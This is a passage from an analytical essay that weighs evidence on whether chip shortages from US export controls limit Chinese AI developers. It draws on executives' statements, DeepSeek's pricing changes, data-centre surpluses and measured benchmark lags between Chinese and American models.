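Liang told investors that DeepSeek had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the American compute. He apparently did not explain what he was comparing, but the sizes of the models offer a clue. The minutes put the largest American models at about 800 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. The transcript behind the kuber.studio post gives about 47 billion for DeepSeek. A training run takes roughly

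operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

so with the same amount of text, the American run would need 800 ÷ 47, or about 17 times as much compute. That is close enough to 20 to suggest that Liang was comparing single training runs.

Comparing whole companies gives a far larger ratio. According to Zhang, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. If each counts as one H100, Google owned about 250 times as much computing power at the start of 2026, though it uses its chips for much besides research.

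For a 20-fold gap, the lag formula gives 10 to 16 months, depending on how fast methods improve. This falls within the six to 18 months that Li reports. Many other ratios would also fit that range, so the agreement hardly tests the formula.

Liang also aimed to cut the lag to between three and six months, and in Wu's translation he wanted DeepSeek's compute to be a larger fraction of America's to do it. At tenfold annual progress, a six-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of 5.7 and a three-month lag to 2.4. DeepSeek would have to go from a twentieth of its rivals' compute to between a sixth and two fifths, unless it found better methods than they did or copied more from them.

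There is reason to doubt the figure of 20,000 chips. In 2024 ChinaTalk cited a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, when the company admitted to only 10,000 older ones. Some of the 50,000 could have been weaker H20s. Even so, Patel's guess is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek having only 20,000 chips, most of them received in the spring of 2026.

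DeepSeek may also have a reason to understate its stock. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, equal to about 8,000 H100s, and more to larger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to support a domestic industry. The remark about noncompliant chips may have reassured investors about supply, but Liang had good reason to keep it from American officials, which makes it more believable than most of the other statements. It also means that evasion of the export controls had eased the shortage Liang was describing.

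### Money or supply

Zhang reports that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters even if it spent all its new money on compute. According to the kuber.studio account, training such a model would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, which Liang could not buy at any price. This difference matters because export controls explain a shortage of chips much better than a shortage of money.

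Supply looks like a larger obstacle than money. At $40,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B300, 50,000 chips would cost $2 billion, a little over a quarter of what DeepSeek had raised. Servers, buildings and failed experiments would add a great deal, though perhaps not enough to use up the rest. In Wu's translation, Liang also said the procurement department would have done brilliantly if it managed to spend 20 billion this year, presumably in yuan, which is only two fifths of the new money.

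Liang's comparison of returns is stronger evidence. He reportedly said that cash in the bank earned about 2 per cent a year, while a chip earned back its price in ten months. A company with that choice would normally keep buying chips until extra ones earned much less. If DeepSeek still expected such a return and had billions of yuan unspent, something other than a lack of money was stopping it from buying more. Price was part of the reason, since Liang also said that DeepSeek would not pay extremely high prices.

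### What else DeepSeek lacked

At the same meeting, Liang described several limits that more chips would not remove, at least not quickly. One was capital. He said China invested far less than the United States, which is hard to reconcile with his 2024 remark that money was never the problem.

Another was labelled data, the examples that people check or write to improve a model in post-training. In a selection of the questions and answers translated by The Low Down (2026), Liang said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. He said that good annotation costs as much in China as in America, and that DeepSeek could not afford it. Later he said that the bottleneck was time, and that the pace at which the work could grow "isn't set by money or cards" (chips). He expected China to solve most of the problem within a year. The two answers conflict about money, but Liang did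 not blame a shortage of chips in either.

Liang also complained that too many Chinese companies were building the same kind of model. He counted perhaps three such companies in the United States and expected China to end up with three or four. If ten companies shared China's chips equally and seven of them quit, the remaining three would each have more than three times as much compute without any new imports.

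Exploratory research apparently needs few chips. Liang compared it to a lucky dip that anyone could join, and said it needed ideas. In Wu's translation, he also expected sales to businesses to be limited by "demand, not compute". In kuber.studio's paraphrase, a compute shortage would set DeepSeek back six months at worst, while losing its researchers would be irreparable.

Liang would probably answer that chip shortages cause some of these problems. He argued that developers with fewer chips run fewer experiments, so their researchers learn more slowly and a compute gap becomes a talent gap. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain everything he attributed to compute. Wu objects that chips don't determine whether a doctor dares to sign off on a model's results, and that applications also depend on data, checking and trust.

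### Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and Moonshot

Other developers spoke more openly and on the record at a summit in Beijing in January 2026. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American compute exceeded China's by one to two orders of magnitude, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He said American companies put much of their compute into next-generation research, while at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute".

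Lin's ratio is well above the national ratio of five to nine that chip counts suggest, but he may have had research in mind. Suppose American companies have nine times as much compute as Chinese ones and put half of it into research, while Chinese companies can spare a tenth. The ratio for research is then

9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45

The two shares are invented, but they show how a moderate gap in chips can become a very large gap in experiments when companies put serving customers first. Lin put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. He also saw some benefit in scarcity, because companies with plenty of chips waste them and have little incentive to fit software closely to hardware.

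Yao Shunyu, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said that if compute proved to be the limit, the main bottlenecks would be chipmaking capacity, especially lithography, and software. But he called "subjective factors" more important. He thought China had plenty of people who could improve on a proven idea but too few who would risk working on an unproven one. American businesses were also more willing to pay for AI.

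Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening. He argued that China's success with open models makes it look stronger than it is, because the best American models are closed. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, focused on getting more from each token of training data. He reported that a new training method had doubled what Moonshot's models learned per token, which also halves the compute needed to reach a given level. Moonshot faced some shortage that made these savings worth pursuing, but data may have been as scarce as chips.

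Tencent's statements are the easiest to check because the company publishes its spending. In November 2025 its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had enough chips for its own Hunyuan models but that the shortage was slowing its cloud business, according to Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*. Tencent put its own use first when chips ran short. In March 2026 Lau said that trouble getting advanced chips had kept 2025 investment below plan. Tencent invested 79 billion yuan that year, slightly more than the 77 billion it invested in 2024, according to Mo and Kim's *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026* (2026).

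In May 2026, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the company's cloud business had long lacked chips but expected more Chinese ones in the second half of the year, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion*. AlphaSense's *Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings* (2026) reports that operating investment then rose to 51.8 billion yuan in the second quarter, almost two thirds of the total for all of 2025. The company's cash-flow figures also imply about 51 billion yuan of advance payments for compute.

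This pattern supports Lau. It also fits McGuire's view that Chinese cloud companies spent little because they could not get chips, and counts against the idea that they simply lacked capital. The evidence is not conclusive, because Tencent was also hiring, promoting its chatbot heavily and building AI agents, so it may have wanted far more compute in 2026 than in 2025.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has spoken more cheerfully about scarcity. In November 2025 he predicted that AI resources would stay scarce for three years, making a bubble unlikely, according to TechNode's *Alibaba CEO says AI bubble unlikely in next three years* (2025). He told investors in May 2026 that there "isn't a single card on our servers that is idle", DIGITIMES reported. If he meant it literally, his statement contradicts the low usage rates Corvino assumed when estimating China's compute from demand.

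### Admissions in technical papers

Papers by engineers are a useful check on what executives say, because other engineers can test some of the papers' claims. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the December 2025 paper introducing that model, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that it knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. They planned to use more compute for pretraining. They also wrote that the model needed more tokens to reach answers of similar quality and did worse on complex tasks, but they did not attribute these weaknesses to a lack of compute.

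The same researchers argued that developers of open models had put too little compute into post-training. DeepSeek had raised its own post-training budget to more than a tenth of the compute it used for pretraining. The shortfall in post-training came partly from how developers divided their chips, and DeepSeek could correct it without getting more chips.

An earlier paper on the hardware behind DeepSeek-V3 describes the effect of American export rules. The company trained the model on H800s, whose links to neighbouring chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900. Its engineers designed the model and the training run to send less data over those links. Chip denial took up engineers' time in this case, but DeepSeek solved the problem and published the solution.

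The chip shortage also affects how developers test ideas. Lin told the Beijing summit that his team ran early experiments on a 1.8-billion-parameter model because it could not run them all on a 7-billion-parameter one. Tests on smaller models can mislead, as Paino's experience at OpenAI shows.

### Those who deny the problem

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, took the opposite view in June 2025. "Don't worry, China has many advantages," he told *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Founder Says U.S. Chip Ban Won’t Hold China Back* (2025). Ren pointed to China's electricity supply, its telecommunications networks and its factories' rapid adoption of AI. But he conceded that Huawei's individual chips were a generation behind American ones.

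Ren was mostly answering a different question from Liang and Lin. Cheap power and factories ready to adopt AI help a country use it widely, even if its best models are somewhat behind, but they do little for a developer that wants to train a larger model next month. Ren's interview is therefore better evidence about what might count as winning than about whether Chinese laboratories have enough chips.

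Liang told investors that Huawei's hardware and software were both good enough and that the only problem was a lack of production capacity, which might last three more years. Yet he also said it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. By Epoch's figures, the gap between the two companies' best chips is about sevenfold, so Liang was either making a different comparison or understating the gap to favor a partner.

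### Audiences and motives

None of these people was a neutral witness, and each had a particular audience.

| Speaker | Audience | Position on chips | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, 2024 | Chinese business press | Bans are the problem, money is not | Explains why DeepSeek needs no investors |
| Liang, 2026 | Investors | Compute explains every gap | A lag that their money can help to close |
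| Lin | Other developers | Deliveries use up the compute | A case for more research compute at Alibaba |
| Lau | Shareholders | Enough for models, too few for the cloud | Excuses slow cloud growth without alarm about models |
| Eddie Wu | Shareholders and customers | Chips are scarce, but Alibaba designs its own | Justifies heavy spending and higher prices |
| Ren | Beijing and the Chinese public, with Washington listening | Controls matter little | Confidence in Huawei; less reason to keep the controls |

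Liang's motive in 2026 is the clearest. According to Fan and Li, DeepSeek was seeking a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan in its next funding round and preparing to go public. His claim that resources account for the whole gap makes investors' money seem more useful than does his admission that nobody yet knows how to solve the next research problem.

Alibaba gains from scarcity even more directly, because it both rents out compute and designs chips. It therefore has little reason to play down a shortage. In remarks that Alibaba Cloud published, the company called its own chip supply an advantage that helps revenue and margins when compute is scarce. Eddie Wu also said customers had accepted higher prices per token, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba’s AI cloud gains ask investors to look past profit decline*.

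Chinese executives have political reasons both to complain about chip shortages and to keep quiet. A public complaint gives Washington evidence that its controls work and might irritate officials in Beijing who want companies to buy Chinese chips, so it deserves some extra weight. But complaining might also persuade Beijing to admit more Nvidia chips, or Washington to sell them. Liang pleased most sides by lamenting the shortage while praising Huawei, although ChinaTalk notes that investors asked more questions about training on Chinese chips than about anything else.

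A motive to complain about chip shortages does not by itself make the developers' complaints false. Executives at rival companies described much the same shortage to different audiences over more than two years, and Tencent's spending and DeepSeek's papers are consistent with their accounts. Their testimony supports the claim that Chinese developers would do more with more chips about as well as testimony can.

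### Scarcity and other limits

Chip shortages are not unique to China. According to DIGITIMES, Google, which the controls do not restrict, was raising its spending forecast in July 2026 because compute remained tight. Most developers, including the leading ones, would buy more chips if they could. Chinese developers' complaints of scarcity are evidence that chips constrain them, but showing that chips are decisive requires evidence about developers that have plenty of them.

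Chinese companies differ so much in how many chips they have that comparing them gives some evidence of how much chips matter. If Lau's reassurance was true, Tencent had enough chips for its own models in late 2025, so a shortage cannot have been the main thing holding Hunyuan back. Tencent recruited Yao, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead the work. If the minutes are right, DeepSeek had less than 1 per cent of the compute that ChinaTalk counted for China as a whole, yet it has repeatedly built some of the country's best models.

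The comparison is imperfect because the large internet companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and all of these developers trail the best American ones. But it supports Liang's argument in 2024, when DeepSeek was even smaller, that if more investment always brought more innovation, the big companies would already have monopolised innovation.

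## What deployed services show about inference shortages

Chinese AI companies raised prices, limited subscriptions and turned new users away in 2026, and some blamed a shortage of chips. American companies rationed their services too, so rationing alone does not show that export controls caused the shortage. Rationing is still better evidence of a shortage than a complaint to investors, because a company that turns customers away gives up revenue.

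### Why serving users competes with research

A chip serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that about 40 per cent of OpenAI's compute goes to inference. Suppose a Chinese developer with 100,000 chips divides them the same way. If demand doubles and the developer cannot get more chips, serving everyone takes 80,000 of them, and the number left for research falls from 60,000 to 20,000.

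The developer can avoid this by charging more or refusing customers. Rationing may therefore mean that a company is protecting its research, so a developer with frustrated users is not necessarily falling behind. Alibaba seems to have put customers ahead of research, if Lin was right that deliveries to customers took up most of its compute.

ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers need their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, for training. China could therefore have enough compute to serve its users but still lack enough of the chips it needs to train the next model.

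Demand has grown largely because each request now takes more computation. Reasoning models write long intermediate steps before they answer. Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also reread much of their earlier work at each step. In The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026), Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing company Infinigence AI, said that an early chatbot exchange involved a few hundred Chinese characters. With reasoning models it grew to about 10,000 tokens, and in 2026 the average passed 50,000.

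Businesses that build AI models into their software use far more tokens than people who chat with the models. ChinaTalk assumes that a casual user consumes about 1,000 tokens a day. At that rate, a business that uses a trillion tokens a year consumes the same number as about 2.7 million casual users.

### Why memory limits the writing of text

A short calculation shows how much memory bandwidth matters for inference. Take a model with 47 billion active parameters, the size that the leaked transcript implied for DeepSeek's, and store each parameter in one byte. Nvidia's H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second from memory, according to ChinaTalk, and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so for one user the chip needs

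reading: (47 × 10⁹ bytes) ÷ (4.8 × 10¹² bytes per second) ≈ 10 milliseconds

calculating: (94 × 10⁹ operations) ÷ (10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 0.1 milliseconds

The processor would spend 99 per cent of its time waiting for data. Operators avoid most of this waste by answering many users at once, because a single reading of the parameters can serve all of them. But each conversation also has its own working data, which the chip has to store and reread for every new token. That data grows with the length of the conversation, so a chip can handle far fewer long agent sessions than short chats. An operator short of memory can put more users on each chip and answer them all more slowly, or turn some away.

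Huawei's 910C can read 3.2 terabytes a second from memory, two thirds as much as Nvidia's H200. Nvidia's B200 can read 8 terabytes a second, and its new Rubin chips can read more than 22.

The choice of model can affect how many users a service can handle even more than the choice of chip. In a study summarised in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Li estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Chinese developers specialise in efficient open models, so they can serve many more people than you would expect from the number of chips they have, as long as customers accept those models.

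### Signs of scarcity

Chinese companies were already rationing AI services in 2024. That June, Fortune (2024) relayed a report that the video company Kuaishou had limited how many people could try Kling, its text-to-video model, to avoid running out of computing capacity.

In February 2026 Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30 per cent for new customers, citing a rapid increase in users (Li and Cash, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*). Fortune (2026) reported that by April other Chinese developers had also raised prices and withdrawn unlimited-use subscriptions.

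DeepSeek blamed chips most directly. According to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*, the company said when it launched its V4 models in April that the larger V4-Pro would cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". It also warned of limited throughput (the amount of text a service can process in a given time). The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek expected the limit to last until Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in large numbers in the second half of the year.

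In the most visible case, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on July 19, two days after launching its Kimi K3 model, citing an unexpected shortage of computing power, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). TechNode (2026) reported that requests had pushed Moonshot's cluster close to its limit and that the company reserved all its capacity for existing subscribers.

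Delayed releases are weaker evidence of inference shortages. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips probably delayed the model, but DeepSeek was struggling to get the chips to work for training and had no finished R2 to serve.

### DeepSeek's changing prices

DeepSeek's prices are harder to reconcile with a simple shortage. In May, a month after it blamed limited capacity for V4-Pro's high price, the company permanently cut that price by three quarters. It then reversed course. These are its prices for a million tokens of V4-Pro's output, where peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing:

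| Date | Peak hours | Other hours |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026, at launch | 24 yuan | 24 yuan |
| May 2026, after the cut | 6 yuan | 6 yuan |
| Late June 2026, planned | 12 yuan | 6 yuan |
| Mid-August 2026 | 27 yuan | 13.5 yuan |

The June plan was meant to improve the "distribution of resources" and make the service more stable, according to an email to customers quoted in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). It apparently never took effect, because Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) describes the price before August as a flat 6 yuan.

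Only the August peak price exceeds the launch price. A customer who used the model evenly around the clock would pay an average of

(7 × 27 + 17 × 13.5) ÷ 24 ≈ 17.4 yuan,

almost three times the price in May but still about a quarter less than at launch. The timetable suggests that DeepSeek was short of chips during the Chinese working day and had room to spare at night. Its own notice, DeepSeek (2026), promotes the cheaper hours as a way for customers to schedule work more flexibly.

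The largest increase was for cached input, which is text the service has already processed and can reuse. Its peak price rose 12-fold, from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million tokens, while the price of output rose 4.5-fold. Agents reuse a lot of text, so the increase affected them heavily. Cached input may have risen most in price because agents had strained the service most.

DeepSeek may have cut its price in May without having chips to spare. It was raising money at the time, and the cut started a price war that ByteDance and Tencent joined, so it may have accepted a strained service in return for more users. The quick reversal suggests that lower prices attracted more work than its chips could handle. But DeepSeek had predicted that V4-Pro would become much cheaper once Huawei's new systems arrived in the second half of the year, and instead it cut the price before then and raised it when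 the systems were due. Its prices evidently depended on competition and demand as well as chip supply.

Prices are also a poor way to compare shortages between countries. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports that after the August rise, V4-Pro cost $3.96 per million output tokens at peak hours, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. The two models have different costs and profit margins, so the price gap is weak evidence of which company had more chips to spare.

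### Discounts and very large token volumes

Later in the year, there were signs that some companies had spare capacity. *Tokens join China's Double 11 for first time* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports that Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek offered discounts of up to 50 per cent on some products for the Double 11 shopping festival in November. A company that could not serve its existing customers would be unlikely to advertise for more. But discounts on some products are compatible with a shortage at busy times, especially if buyers use many of their tokens in the evening.

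ByteDance's Doubao model processed more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June, The Business Times reports. A country that can do this is clearly not too short of chips to offer AI to the public on a huge scale. How many chips it takes is much less clear. ChinaTalk's demand estimate assumed that one H100e processes about 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, Doubao alone would need

180 trillion ÷ (0.8 million × 24) ≈ 9.4 million H100e,

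more than three times what ChinaTalk counted for all of China at the end of 2025. Most of Doubao's tokens must therefore take much less work than ChinaTalk assumed. Many are probably input, which chips process in bulk, or come from small models. Token totals show how popular a service is but are nearly useless for estimating its compute.

### How idle and scarce chips can coexist

Reports of empty Chinese data centres seem to contradict this evidence of shortages. China announced over 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024 and had completed at least 150 by the end of 2024, according to TechSpot, and many owners then struggled to find customers. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* cites an estimate that Chinese AI data centres supplied 1.7 billion chip-hours in the first half of 2024, of which customers used only 560 million. That is equivalent to 260,000 of about 390,000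 chips sitting idle for the full six months. In September 2024, renting Nvidia chips was cheaper in China than in the United States.

Part of the surplus was temporary. Companies had rushed to buy chips in 2023, when dozens wanted to train their own large models. Most gave up in 2024, before demand for inference had grown enough to use the spare capacity. Industry experts expected the surplus to last until about the middle of 2025.

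Other causes lasted longer. An Lin of Alibaba Cloud described "fake" clusters of 10,000 chips, whose owners had spread the chips over several sites, so no one could use them together to train a large model. Many buyers had no experience of running a data centre. State-owned telecom companies and local governments often installed Chinese chips that still needed a lot of software work before developers could use them well. Many of the idle sites had been built for large training runs and were poorly suited to answering users quickly, according to TechRadar.

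The surplus remained in July 2026, a year after those experts expected it to end. Amanda Liang reported in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (2026) that advanced chips were scarce while some weaker ones stood underused because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a local network company, said at a Shanghai conference in November that surplus and shortage "exist at the same time", according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). He added that places with cheap power lacked customers and that capacity ran short at busy hours but stood idle at others. DeepSeek's two-part prices are one response to this uneven demand over the day.

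An empty data centre also doesn't imply idle chips, because landlords rent out buildings and power, and tenants usually bring the chips. A country that can build data centres faster than it can obtain chips would be expected to have vacant space. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) finds high vacancy in China alongside a shortage of AI capacity. It puts China's data centres at more than 24 gigawatts and expects America's to reach 56 by the end of 2026. China therefore has over two fifths as much data-centre capacity as the United States but only about a ninth to a fifth as much AI compute. The comparison is rough because both power totals include ordinary servers, but it suggests that China does not lack buildings or electricity.

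Idle chips weaken the case for chip denial in one respect. If weak chips sit unused because China lacks the software or competent operators to run them, it could get more compute by fixing those problems, and Washington cannot stop it from doing so. Until then, the chip counts overstate how much compute Chinese developers can use.

### Controls or demand

American companies had similar trouble. Fortune reported that by April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and imposed usage limits to cope with demand, and it described Chinese developers as following them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. Chinese companies would probably have rationed some services in 2026 even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips.

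Moonshot's pause shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a shortage. In *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, Shen (2026) presented it as a sign of China's difficulties with AI chips. But demand had far exceeded the company's forecast within 48 hours, and a young American company that suddenly became successful might also have run out of capacity. More than 70 per cent of new users after the launch came from outside China, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*.

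The controls should affect how a developer can respond to a shortage. An American developer can buy or rent Nvidia's best chips if it has the money and is willing to wait, while a Chinese one has to find Huawei chips, smuggled chips or a foreign data centre willing to rent to it. DeepSeek supported this account in its April statements, when it named high-end compute as the constraint and Huawei's production as the remedy. *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Nuying Huang, 2026) also reports an analysis that found restricted access to high-end chips to be the most critical burden on the cost of producing tokens in China.

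The controls therefore probably made the Chinese shortage worse and more expensive to relieve, but nobody has measured by how much. A better test would compare how long Chinese and American companies took to restore normal service after similar surges in demand.

### From service to revenue to more chips

Serving users also brings in money, which developers can spend on more chips to build better models and attract more users. If this loop works for American developers and chip denial breaks it for Chinese ones, an inference shortage today could widen the capability gap later.

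The loop seems to work in the United States. Epoch AI finds that rapid growth in revenue and funding has allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to expand their compute faster than the world as a whole. It estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That would be 2 to 3 million H100e, about as much as ChinaTalk counted for all of China. But investors supplied part of the money, so the growth in their compute reflects expected revenue as well as revenue already earned.

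Chinese services are earning more too, despite the shortage. Zhipu's revenue from selling access to its models rose about sixtyfold in a year, and Alibaba Cloud's revenue from tokens grew more than 15-fold in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times. Both probably started from small amounts. Alibaba's much larger AI cloud and computing business grew 53 per cent in the third quarter, to 61 billion yuan, according to TMTPost's *Token经济时代，中国云厂商开始分道扬镳*. But the company expects slower growth until its own chips ship, according to *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026).

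A lack of revenue has not stopped the largest Chinese companies from investing either. Everlyn and colleagues report that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and that all three spent more cash than their businesses generated. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices rather than more computing power, since the cost of some memory chips had more than doubled.

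A Chinese lab that earns more money may still be unable to get the best chips. Moonshot's annualised revenue rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, before K3 was released, and Sacra lists $1 billion for 2026. The company wants to train a significantly larger model, K4, but needs more of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips to do so, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*. Huawei's chips could help Moonshot serve more customers and earn money to fund K4, but they are less suitable for training it.

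Chinese developers can partly get around the shortage by releasing open models. Moonshot lets other companies run K3 on their own chips, so the model can reach far more users than Moonshot's own cluster could serve, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. This helps Chinese models spread abroad even when their developers are short of compute. But much of the revenue may go to the companies that own the chips, leaving Moonshot with less to spend on K4.

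## Measured gaps between American and Chinese models

The best Chinese models of 2026 have trailed the best American ones by two to eight months, depending on who tests them and how. The lag tends to be shorter on public benchmarks than on tests that developers have never seen. Even eight months looks short beside the gap in chips, so supporters of denying China chips have to explain how Chinese developers stay so close.

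### How to measure a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between when a publicly available closed model first had the same score and when the developer published the open model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score.

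The measured lag depends on the dates compared. Moonshot had sold access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, and using that date gives a lag of 52 days. The lag also grows by a day each day until the next Chinese release, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days. The calculation will include the newest American models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, only when a Chinese model matches them.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines several dozen benchmarks into one score, which allows comparisons over a longer period than any single test does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 on this scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November 2025, a little under seven months after OpenAI's o3 passed that level in April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also released that November, scored 154. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a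 year since September 2024. At that rate, the nine-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking equals about eight months, which is close to the lag behind o3.

The lag in months and the gap in points agreed less well in 2026. Open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January, with an average gap of 8 points, according to Epoch AI. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal a lag of seven months. The most likely explanation is that the leading score was rising much faster than before, perhaps by 24 points a year. A lag in months can therefore stay short while the difference in what the models can do grows.

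CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with some level of ability and each task as an exam question with some level of difficulty. The chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

and a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI rescales ability so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its tests GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That difference multiplies the odds by 14, so on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

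### The latest results

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged behind American ones by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Every leading model on its index since 2023 has been American.

Estimates of the gap in 2026 differ. CAISI found in May that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the June model from Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, comparable to GPT-5.2 from the previous December. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, compared open and closed models on hacking ability alone and put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the newer Chinese model comparable to an Anthropic model from June.

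The shortest lags come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, used the index to calculate how far each record-setting open model trailed. Raschka used the same company's Progress Index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions.

| Chinese model | Who measured it | American model it matched | Lag |
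|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yaroslavvb | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (hacking only) | AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (hacking only) | AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

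All of these models have open weights, but the best Chinese model may be closed. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their strongest models closed. No independent evaluator seems to have published an estimate of the lag for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. American laboratories also hold models back. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before the public could use it, so the lag between released models may differ from the lag between the best models the laboratories have built.

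### Why the tests disagree

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models about two months old. CAISI used different tests and found it level with models eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them. On GPQA Diamond, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

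*How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

One explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests, for instance by training on similar questions, which raises the models' scores more than their skill. The prompt can also affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 per cent worse in mathematics without a prompt supplied by Zhipu. The difficulty of the test matters too. Models from both countries now score above 90 per cent on the mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a gap to appear. PortBench is secret and hard, so its results cannot separate the effects of tuning and difficulty.

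How Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, compares with American models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at designing web pages in comparisons run by the evaluator Arena. It also beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the leading models at hacking. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that its overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. Both results can be right, since building a web page and breaking into a browser take different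 skills.

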